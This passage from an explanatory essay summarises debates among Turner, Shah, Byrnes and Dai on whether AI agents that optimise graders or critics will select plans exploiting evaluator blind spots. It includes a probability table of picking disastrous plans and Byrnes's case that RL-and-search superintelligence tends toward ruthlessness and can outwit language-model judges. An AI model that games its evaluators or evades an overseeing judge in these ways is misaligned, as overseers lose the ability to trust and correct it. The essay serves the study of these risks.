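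Another participant, who defended Turner's position, argued that two things must go right for a grader-optimiser to work. The actor must want high evaluations, and the grader must not be fooled by any plan the actor can think of. The alternative needs only an actor that wants diamonds, because the actor's own intelligence then helps it to keep pursuing them. Shah agreed that the grader-optimiser had two requirements but did not think this settled the matter, because he regards both difficulties as forms of one problem, judging the AI's plans accurately. By the end they agreed that neither design was obviously better. The other participant still leaned towards instilling values, while Shah leaned towards graders for cases where people do not yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out.

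### Where they part

Byrnes objects to Turner's picture by taking the designer's point of view. Suppose he tries to build an AI that wants diamonds in his sense of the word. Its plan may exploit the difference between his concept of a diamond and the grader's or, if there is no grader, between his concept and the AI's. In the second case, Byrnes would see a loophole where the AI sees a brilliant way to make diamonds. Turner's version seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer.

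Byrnes also thinks Turner's arguments work best against simple graders that never change, cannot recognise a suspicious plan and face an enormous range of options. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns could lose a few of them and still work. Byrnes then distinguishes two claims. The first is that an agent carries out plans because they score well in its own evaluation, just as people do what they feel motivated to do. He regards this as almost true by definition. The second is that the agent thinks about its own evaluations and tries to raise them, as a hedonist does. Turner replied that he objected only to the second claim and could find no real disagreement.

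The distinction clears Turner's agent of one charge but does not remove the tendency of search to select overrated plans. A planner like TD-MPC2's has no thoughts about its critic and still picks plans that the critic overrates. The risk depends on where the plans come from as well as on how many the agent considers. Take the earlier critic with a blind spot, which prefers any disaster to a good plan, and vary the share of disasters among independently drawn plans. The chance of choosing a disaster is then as follows:

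| Share of disasters among the plans proposed | 3 plans considered | 512 plans considered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.5% |

Turner says that he rarely considers more than about three plans, and that most of the work goes into deciding what to think about next. His argument relies on both the number of plans and the share of disastrous ones being small. Shah replies that considering only three plans is not inherently safe, because safety then depends on the process that generated them. Byrnes expects a larger share of plans to be disastrous when an agent is inventive.

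Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, objected that people fall for scams, join cults and invent harmful ideologies even though they consider few plans. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search as much as a society does. Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but noted that in many of Dai's examples other people were deliberately spreading the ideas. Dai also warned that an AI that searches less thoroughly would lose to competitors that search more. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that considers every possible plan must also spend effort defending its judgement against the worst of them.

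Turner and Shah also disagree about whether the agent itself tries to avoid being fooled. Turner's diamond-maker would want to avoid plans that only seem to produce diamonds, because it wants diamonds. This should lower the share of disasters among its proposals, whereas a grader-optimiser's search for weaknesses in its grader would raise it. Shah asks what the agent would count as an error. If it could run its factories slightly more efficiently by allowing more impurities, it would have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and nothing guarantees that its answer would match its designers'. The agent that fills the universe with quartz has not been fooled by its own standards. Wanting to avoid errors can therefore help an agent protect the values it has, but not correct any that were wrong from the start.

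The same dispute arises over actors that learn from a critic but don't consult it when they act. In a separate exchange, one participant argued that such an actor has no reason to counterfeit money, even if its critic would score counterfeiting highly, because it never counterfeited during training and so the critic's error never shaped its habits. The other replied that an actor picks up its critic's biases. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will favour actions that produce them, and a flexible actor that later finds a bucket of blue paint may start painting diamonds blue.

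Experiments give some support to both views. The CoinRun agent kept running past the wall that its critic scored highest, so an actor need not favour the states its critic scores highest. But TD-MPC2's policy network moved towards actions that its critic overrated. How many of its critic's errors an actor inherits probably depends on whether training uses the critic only to reduce noise or has the actor maximise the critic's score directly.

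### Byrnes's view in 2026

Byrnes now attributes the danger to how an AI becomes capable. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that can run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific fields. Random actions would never achieve this, so the AI must have some way of finding the right ones. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI may have learned to imitate people, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

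A consequentialist is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, while an imitator is not ruthless by default because most of the people it copies are not. Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning and planning turn harmless-sounding objectives, such as making people happy, into dangerous ones, as in his heroin example.

In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes considers using a learned model as the objective. Engineers have generated images that maximise the output of an image classifier, and the results are bizarre patterns or noise. Byrnes expects that a resourceful person paid to get the highest possible score from a language model judge would become an expert at tricking it. He also predicts that developers would weaken any penalty on unfamiliar plans once they wanted more inventive ones.

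The same post answers an objection inspired by shard theory, that reinforcement learning does not produce perfect maximisers. Byrnes agrees, but sees no reason to expect imperfect maximisers to be kind. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. He also does not expect early kind behaviour to grow into real kindness if the reward is a supervisor's smile. The concept of a smile is easier to learn than kindness and more closely tied to the reward, so the agent will probably come to want smiles. He suspects that he and the shard theorists often misunderstand each other because the shard theorists have in mind agents that learn without planning, while he expects human-level AI to plan.

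Byrnes calls this way of building AI terrifying, but he does not think it is certain to be fatal. He believes that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, and that most people avoid ruthlessness because their innate rewards respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. He thinks a safe design probably exists, although nobody has found it.

### Why language models are only partly an exception

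Byrnes applies the argument only partly to present language models because he thinks their ability comes mostly from imitating human text, and that later reinforcement learning explains only a small part of what they write. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he and his interviewer discuss this later training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. Byrnes's impression is that it makes the models more ruthless, to the extent that it affects them.

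He does not expect this exception to last. In the February post he argues that imitation alone cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already written. He says developers will either find a way to give language models the full power of consequentialism or reach superintelligence with another design that has it. He thinks the second is more likely, and expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

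Probably the best objection, made by a commenter, is that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language-model training, and a model that starts by imitating humans might become a consequentialist with human-like goals. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, and asked whether they would build new sciences and technologies as humanity did. He argues that they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. A working method would have to select ideas by their results, and over the centuries this selection would weaken the influence of the original human text.

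The commenter replied that people in the box would also select ideas by results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. If a model has absorbed something like those instincts from human text, they might guide its later learning. Byrnes doubts that models can imitate the learning process itself. He thinks a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but cannot learn a subject missing from its training data the way Joe would. Individual discoveries by language models do not settle this, because his claim is about knowledge that builds on itself for centuries without new human data.

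Another reader thought that a capable language model with interpretability tools could judge an agent reliably. The reader argued that catching a cheating agent should be easier than cheating undetected, and that better tools would widen the advantage. Byrnes expects the agent to develop concepts that are new to the judge. He compares the judge to a model trained only on text from before 1930 and asked about the ethics of social media accounts. An honest expert could explain the background to the judge, but here the explanation would come from the agent being judged.
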